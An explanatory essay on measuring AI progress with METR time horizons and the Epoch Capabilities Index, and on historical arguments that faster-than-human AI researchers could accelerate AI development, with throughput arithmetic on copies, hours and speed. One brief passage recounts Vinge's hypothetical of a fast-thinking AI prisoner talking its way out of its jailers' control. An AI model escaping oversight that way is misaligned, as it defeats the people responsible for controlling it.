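# The rate of AI progress over the next two decades and the argument from faster-than-human working speed

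## How the pace of AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in recent years, and forecasters disagree about how far it will advance by about 2046. One argument for a very large advance is based on working speed. AI programs need no sleep, can do many kinds of mental work faster than people, and can run as thousands of copies at once. If they take over AI research, many years of progress might happen in a few. Sceptics reply that thinking is only part of research. Experiments need time and computing power, chip factories and power stations take years to build, useful data may run short, and companies and governments are slow to adopt new tools.

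Developers make an AI model by *training* it, which means a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a huge body of examples or score well on practice problems. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used in training. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the calculations. To tell whether progress is speeding up, researchers need to measure its current speed, but capability has no natural unit. They rely mostly on two substitutes, one based on the length of tasks and the other on pooled test scores.

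### The time horizon

The non-profit METR rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an outcome that a computer can score. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it has no reliable times and falls back on expert estimates.) The AI model then makes six independent attempts at every task. Success is common on short tasks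 and rare on long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. If β were 0.6, the model's 80% horizon would be about a fifth of h.

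A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though it is easily mistaken for how long the model can work alone. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, opens with the statement that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model's actual run is usually much shorter because, according to METR, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not measure that speed. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

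On METR's chart the horizon has grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, which is slightly more than a threefold rise each year. METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with more tasks and found a doubling time of only 89 days for models released since 2024, which would compound to about seventeenfold in a year. Other estimates are nearer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which would be an eightfold rise each year. After two years, the horizon would be 64 times as long with a four-month doubling time, compared with nearly 300 times as long with an 89-day one.

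In May 2026 METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails as well as many that it solves. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one more success or failure can shift it by many hours. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been real or a statistical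 artefact, and the width of the interval supports that conclusion.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) can no longer distinguish between the best models once they approach full marks. To address this, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks to give each model one score, and a model needs results from at least four of them to receive a score.

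Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average of their scores would be useless, because 90% on an easy benchmark may indicate less ability than 30% on a hard one. Epoch AI's solution comes from the statistics of school examinations. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the formula for a companion index that covers only mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and with a set to 1, a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. The ECI applies the same kind of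 curve to whole benchmarks.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In early September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best available score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard gave an estimate in December 2025 of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

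Put next to each other, the horizons that Lee reports and the scores from Epoch AI look like this:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

In the fourteen months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 12 points and the time horizon became 18 times as long. The same progress looks steady on the first scale and explosive on the second, so the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" is incomplete unless the speaker names the scale.

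In April 2026, Epoch tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the later data. Two straight lines best described the first three measures, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch did not commit to an exact rate.

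WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained much for. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes them well suited to *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for results that pass a check, and developers have used it heavily on these subjects. Part of the speed-up since 2024 may therefore be specific to work that a computer can check.

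### Readings from November 2026

Two publications by METR in November 2026 point to somewhat different conclusions. For the first, its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. They reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this passage. METR's overall judgement was that progress had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

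That is the strongest sign so far that the pace has recently changed, but it has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, accepts the finding but grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it.

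A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores supports his view. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the gain was about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But Claude Opus 5, released in late July, scored a point lower than Fable 5, and ending the comparison there lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Each score is also uncertain by 1.5 to 4 points in either direction. The public scores are consistent with a doubled pace but don't establish one, and the case for a doubling rests on models that only Anthropic and its visitors have seen.

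METR's second publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed the shortage of long tasks by updating the time-horizon chart on 20 November with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, which is within the range of earlier measurements, so results on the longer tasks so far show neither a slowdown nor a clear further acceleration.

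METR also gave the models tasks that call for judgement, and they did badly. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Computing power and better methods

Researchers usually split past progress into growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year. A 2024 estimate found that algorithmic efficiency grows about three times a year, so the compute needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months. Later estimates of efficiency growth range from six to ten times a year, and all of these figures have wide margins of error.

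Gains in training compute and in efficiency multiply. If a developer uses 4.5 times as much training compute as a year ago, and its methods have become three times as efficient, the new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods on 13.5 times last year's compute (4.5 × 3). If the methods had become eight times as efficient instead, the multiple would be 36.

The choice of estimate also changes which factor contributed more to the gain. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, training compute accounts for 58% of the gain in the first case and 42% in the second. This matters for the argument from working speed because faster researchers can find better methods directly, whereas more computing power also takes chips, electricity and money.

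Efficiency is hard to measure partly because it depends on the target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5 times a year. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, gives a faster rate. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Over roughly two years, that is nearly sixfold a year. Techniques tuned to one such contest may do little for a model thousands of times larger, and neither figure measures what a finished model can do for its users.

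Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent, which they are not. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. A developer whose supply of chips stopped growing could not count on better methods alone to keep delivering gains at the old threefold or sixfold rate.

### The year of progress as a unit

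A convenient unit for discussing acceleration is the *year of progress at the recent pace*, meaning the amount AI capability advanced per calendar year from 2024 to 2026. This is 14 or 15 points on the ECI, or three or four doublings of the time horizon on METR's chart. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are 36 ECI points apart, which is two and a half such years, although the advance took more than three calendar years because progress was slower at first. If AI research sped up until the best ECI score rose 29 points in twelve months, that would be two years of progress in one calendar year.

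The unit works reasonably well for comparisons over a few years but is hard to interpret over twenty. Twenty years of progress at the recent pace would add nearly 300 points to the ECI, eight times the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5, and no existing benchmark could measure such a score or indicate what it would mean.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI measures with a thermometer. One more degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one more point of AI capability may not always be the same amount of improvement. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it may not show how much better, and we need to know that to say whether progress is accelerating or slowing.

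A model's usefulness can grow faster or slower than its score on an index. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 35% of the time, and someone has to check everything it does. A modest rise to 99% per step changes what the model is good for, because it now finishes the job about 90% of the time and its owner may start to let it work unchecked. Usefulness grows more slowly than the index when scores rise on work that few people need, or when the model cannot do one step that the rest of the job depends on.

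METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, as METR acknowledges. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no dealings with other people. METR's human completion times come from people new to each problem, who are slower than someone who knows the project. Models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests. Although horizons were already growing fast, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) conceded that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart reveals almost nothing about the replacement of human workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers was small and biased. That seems too strong, since the measure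 has ranked successive models sensibly, but it is a fair objection to reading "one week" on the chart as a week of somebody's job.

Evidence from real work has begun to appear. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the two companies. The tasks that models complete there are far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. On OpenAI's own research work, the gap widened from June to October 2026, as the horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and the figures come from the companies themselves, but they cover work that somebody needed done.

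## The argument that faster thinking brings faster progress

Machines do not yet carry out most AI research, so there is no data on what would happen if they did. The case for a great speed-up rests on an argument about sixty years old. Early versions of the argument differ on what would cause the speed-up: machines that are smarter than people, machines in great numbers, or machines that think faster.

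### The early versions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, bases its argument on intelligence and gives speed little part. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. He granted that machines were ahead in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, but he thought people were ahead in imagination.

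"Unquestionably" is too strong. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the explosion may never happen if improvements get harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that clever machines cannot supply.

Twenty years later, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, based the argument on the number of researchers and put it into equations. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many machine researchers as human ones, the cost would therefore halve every two years. Cheaper computing would pay for more machine researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. In symbols:

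dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community alone counted as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years.

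For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback produces most of the growth.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and that his depended on engineers continuing to find new ways to make computing cheaper. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, arriving in a single year. That comparison rests on the assumption that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast.

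In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a reason why thinking speed should matter. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can imagine what would happen first, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still, and to create even more intelligent machines at ever shorter intervals. Simulation is a plausible way to save time on real-world trials, at least where accurate simulation is possible.

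The historical record gives the idea little support. In an email exchange (Finney and Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that it sped up only a little in the twentieth century, when computers became vastly faster. One reply, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, was that simulation may make little difference until the tools pass some threshold. That could be true, but then past experience can't confirm the idea.

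### Yudkowsky's series

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes its starting point, that computer performance doubles every couple of years under the direction of "constant, unenhanced minds".

Suppose each doubling takes two years of research work, and AI programs that think exactly as fast as people take over that work. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers. But the programs themselves run on computers, so they now think twice as fast, and they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

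2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4

The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. The series would matter even if it stopped after ten doublings, which would make computers about a thousand times as fast. Those ten doublings would take a day or two less than four years, compared with twenty years at the old pace. Each doubling would still take two years as the researchers experience time.

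The total is finite because Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling needs g times as much work as the last. The researchers become twice as fast with each doubling, so each calendar interval is g/2 times the one before. If g is less than 2, the intervals shrink and add up to 4 / (2 − g) years. If g is 2 or more, they never shrink and the total grows without limit.

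| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First four intervals (years) | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | No limit |

When the work doubles each time, it cancels the gain in speed, and computers improve at the same rate as before. When the work triples, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

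The two-year starting figure also has a problem. Replying to the same passage, Damien Sullivan (1998) pointed out that chip designers already used each generation of computers to lay out and simulate the next, so their minds were not "unenhanced". Some of the feedback that Yudkowsky expected in the future was already happening, and it had produced steady doublings without shortening the intervals between them.

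*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines how quickly the intervals must shrink for their total to stay finite. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they get as short as you like, but their total grows without limit. Halving them each time is more than enough to keep the total finite. If each round of improvement must take some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is.

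Progress could still accelerate dramatically even if each round took a minimum time. If engineers needed three months per round to build and install the new computers, however fast the researchers thought, ten doublings would take about six and a half years. After that, computers would double in speed roughly every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a similar pattern as quite plausible, in which progress speeds up as machines take over, continues for a while at a faster exponential rate, and finally levels off.

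In a 1998 email, Yudkowsky called his series of doublings an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument". He admitted that he had no grounds for assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities, but still considered the scenario pessimistic because it left out any increase in intelligence. Hanson replied that it was by far the most technical argument about timing he could find on Yudkowsky's web pages. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side formally state the return it expects from reinvested thinking, so that historical evidence could count against its position.

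### Four premises

Without the infinity, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Machines do the work of AI research.
2. They work more hours than people, and faster.
3. Progress depends on how much research work gets done.
4. Nothing else limits it.

If these are all true and machines do ten times as much research work in a year as people did, AI makes ten years of progress in one. The pace rises once and could then stay constant. Yudkowsky's series also requires that progress make the researchers themselves faster, so that the multiple keeps growing. The two claims are easy to confuse, but even a constant speed-up would be momentous, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a tenfold one could already be dangerous.

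The evidence on whether AI can do the research is mixed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It divides AI research into engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and science, such as choosing hypotheses and designing experiments. AI appeared to be most useful for engineering. One participant from a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Models have improved a lot since then, but METR failed to get a single useful test design from them in November 2026, which suggests that they are still weaker at science.

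Working hours and speed are easier to check because anyone can time a model against a person. The total amount of work also depends on how many copies a developer can afford to run.

It is less certain how much progress additional research work brings. If the number of researchers doubles, some may duplicate each other's work, and the easy discoveries tend to come first, so studies of diminishing returns in other fields of research are directly relevant.

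Hardly anyone would defend the last premise as it stands. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible *bottlenecks*, meaning inputs whose scarcity limits overall progress however plentiful the other inputs become. Human labour could be one, if machines can do only part of the job. Others could be data and the computing power needed for experiments, training, and running the machine researchers themselves. Toner and colleagues' most extreme scenario is a rapid expansion of AI capabilities "if persistent bottlenecks did not emerge". The main disagreement is about how soon these limits would take effect and how much they would slow progress.

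AI researchers are divided on the argument as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the claim that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this is broadly correct, and the answers have changed little since 2016. Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their workshop and cautioned that new data may not resolve it, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

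### Speed, number and quality

Vinge himself raised what became the standard objection to relying on speed. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the same example to argue against the singularity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that people are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs".

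The objection is right about dogs, but the argument from working speed assumes a machine that can already do a human researcher's job. A competent researcher with a thousand years to work would presumably discover a good deal. The objection is therefore strongest against the premise that machines can do the research, since speeding up a model that designs useless experiments would only produce more of them.

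Vinge thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined superintelligence by quality, describing it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter.

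These advantages suit different kinds of work. When every step of a proof depends on the one before, ten mathematicians can't finish it ten times as quickly, but one mathematician who thinks ten times as fast can. Such work depends on *serial speed*, which is how fast one running copy of an AI system completes steps that must follow one another. Ten researchers working at ordinary speed can test a thousand unrelated ideas as quickly as one who works ten times as fast. Neither speed nor number helps much if the problem needs an idea that none of the researchers would ever have.

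Large numbers may also help more or less than a headcount suggests. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff wrote that it is better to have "two experts in the same head than two in the same room". He reasoned that two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, and that scientists who communicate well produce far more. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science. Hutter was less sure, because although an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, he saw no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and its intelligence.

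In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they would work well together. If every two years of the machines' own time produced a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, Yudkowsky's series would apply again, and both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level within four calendar years.

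Hutter used a thought experiment about a simulated society to argue that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If the computers running the simulation get faster and everything in it speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the world outside seems to slow down. But people outside would see the society's inventions arrive faster and faster, which matters for a forecast because forecasts are about calendar time.

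He also considered what happens when only part of the system speeds up. If only the surroundings speed up, the thinker has more information for each decision but less time to reason about it. If only the thinker speeds up, it can reflect longer on each observation, but observations arrive more slowly from its point of view. Hutter expected better decisions in this case too, though probably only up to a limit, because there is only so much to learn from a given amount of information. Sandberg (2018) similarly warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones if they rest on little data. He adds that sensing and communication already operate at physical speed limits.

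AI research falls somewhere between these cases. In Yudkowsky's series, the computers get faster, which speeds up the researchers and any experiment that runs on a computer, but not a chip factory. If a company instead makes its models answer faster on the same chips and changes nothing else, its researchers work faster but their experiments take as long as before.

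## How much more work machines can do in a year

The argument from working speed assumes that machines work more hours than people, and faster. How much work a group of AI researchers gets through in a year depends on how many copies run, how many hours each one runs, and how fast it works in that time:

work = copies × hours × speed

If 1,000 copies each ran for 8,000 hours a year at three times human speed, they would do 24 million human-hours of work. A person who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 hours a year, so the copies would do the work of 12,500 people. That assumes every hour is useful, which is far from true at present.

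### Hours

A machine that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as someone with a 40-hour week. If that person takes four weeks of holiday, the machine works about 4.6 times as many hours over the year.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), count round-the-clock work as only "a factor of 3". They don't derive the number, but it matches a 24-hour day divided by an 8-hour one, or a 168-hour week divided by a 56-hour working week. Long weeks are common at the leading AI companies, so 3 may fit their researchers better than 4.2.

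Waiting lowers the factor further. When companies use AI for research, they mostly use *agents*, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. An agent has to wait for those commands to finish. It may also complete a job at seven in the evening and have nothing to do until someone gives it another at nine the next morning. If waiting takes up a third of the week, the factor falls from 4.2 to 2.8.

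An agent that works three times as fast as a person needs work that would take a person 42 hours to stay busy for those 14 hours overnight, either as one long task or as a queue of short ones. Until people trust agents with that much work, most of the extra hours will go unused.

Computers worked at night before there were agents. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that researchers commonly launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning. With agents, more work can get done because an agent can read the results during the night and start the next batch.

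### Speed

Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, which it described as up to 14 times the standard speed. That puts the standard speed at about 54 tokens a second. The human figures below are rough, and the figure for thinking is an assumption by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

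| Activity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 1 |
| Person thinking (Aschenbrenner's assumption) | 1.7 |
| Person reading | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |

By this comparison, the standard model thinks roughly 32 times as fast as a person, and the Ultrafast model thinks 450 times as fast. But METR found AI systems only several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Part of the difference is that models use a lot of tokens. A reasoning model may write pages of intermediate steps to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. The rest is time spent waiting for tools.

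Suppose a task takes a person an hour. An agent writes 40,000 tokens to do it, which takes about 12 minutes at the standard speed, and waits another 8 minutes for its programs to run. It finishes in 20 minutes, three times as fast as the person. Ultrafast generates text 14 times as fast, which cuts the writing to less than a minute, but the programs still take 8 minutes to run. The agent then finishes in about 9 minutes, a little more than twice as fast as at the standard speed.

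A model can also save time by writing less. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announcement, Sol came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad index of benchmarks while taking 61% less time, or about 2.6 times as fast. On an index of coding tasks, it scored slightly higher than Fable 5 with less than half the output tokens. Tokens per second is therefore a poor guide to working speed, even for comparing two models.

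### Why speed is expensive

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes all the text so far, calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and starts again. The tenth token depends on the ninth, so the model can't simply write both at once on different chips. Reading is quicker because every token of a document already exists, so the chips can process them together.

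The chips running a model have to fetch its numbers from memory for each new token. The rate at which they can fetch data is their *memory bandwidth*. If a model uses 100 billion one-byte numbers per token, and its group of chips can fetch 5 trillion bytes a second, each round of fetching takes a fiftieth of a second. The model then can't write more than 50 tokens a second, however quickly the chips do arithmetic.

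Chips serving only one conversation would spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Operators avoid this by running many conversations together, so that the chips fetch each number once and use it for, say, a hundred conversations. Each conversation still gets nearly 50 tokens a second, and the group produces nearly 5,000.

Making each conversation faster reduces the total number of tokens the same chips produce. An operator can spread the model over more chips so that each has less to fetch, but the chips must then exchange partial results many times per token. Those exchanges take time, so ten times the chips give less than ten times the speed. The operator can also run fewer conversations together. Each conversation has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chips must also fetch, so running fewer together speeds up each one. But each fetch of the model then serves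 fewer conversations.

Both software and hardware can soften this trade-off. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, because checking text, like reading it, doesn't have to go one token at a time. Cerebras, whose chips run Ultrafast, builds very large chips with the memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, which makes fetching data much faster. This memory takes up a lot of room for the data it holds, so a large model needs many chips. OpenAI launched Ultrafast for a select group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

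Memory had also grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to a May 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page.

### Copies

The best-known estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run is in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected tens of millions of chips to be available for running models by 2027, at about a dollar an hour each. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, cost 3 cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. If each chip produced that many an hour, about 30 million chips would produce a trillion tokens an hour.

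He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour would match the thinking of nearly 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million. He then reserved half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" working day and night.

The price assumption has held up well. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far better model than GPT-4 Turbo, also costs 3 cents per thousand tokens of output. The assumption of 100 tokens a minute is weaker, and Aschenbrenner called it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. If a model needs 40,000 tokens to do an hour's worth of human work, like the agent in the example above, his figure of 100 million people falls to 15 million.

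Aschenbrenner also considered running fewer copies at a higher speed. He used the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that an operator can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 2, one copy at four times the speed replaces eight, and total output halves. With k = 5, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125, and output falls to a fifth.

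Aschenbrenner started with 100 million copies working at 5 times human speed, took k to be about 5, and arrived at a million copies at about 100 times human speed. This appears to count speed twice, because his 100 million came from counting tokens and so already included how fast each copy works. At 5 times human speed, 20 million copies would produce all those tokens. Dividing 20 million by 125 leaves 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, with the combined output of 20 million people rather than 100 million.

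The corrected number of copies is close to that in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Greenblatt and Lifland use its example of a company with about 200,000 copies that match the best human researchers and work at 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to 10 million people. Greenblatt got similar numbers from his own estimate. His speedup of 50 already includes the factor of 3 for round-the-clock work, so the copies need to be only about 17 times as fast as a person while both are working. Part of that 17-fold speedup comes from better coordination and from handing easy steps to weaker models.

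Greenblatt estimates that each copy would need about ten H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used by AI companies. The 200,000 copies would therefore occupy 2 million of the 10 million H100s he assumes the company has. He concedes that the first AI researchers of this quality might be fewer and slower, because they may need a great deal of computing power to reason well. In that case, he says, the scenario may describe a later period, after costs have fallen.

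Another way to get more copies is to use a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as Sol. On OpenAI's index of AI research tasks, it scored 41.9%, compared with 57.9% for Sol and 41.7% for GPT-5.5, the company's previous flagship. A developer that accepts the previous flagship's level of skill can therefore run many more copies. But running more copies for research may leave fewer for customers, and Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

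### What the laboratories run

In January 2026 agents did little of the work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays, each defined as eight hours of running time, for every human workday. That is about 25 agent-hours per person per working day, or roughly one agent running continuously for each person.

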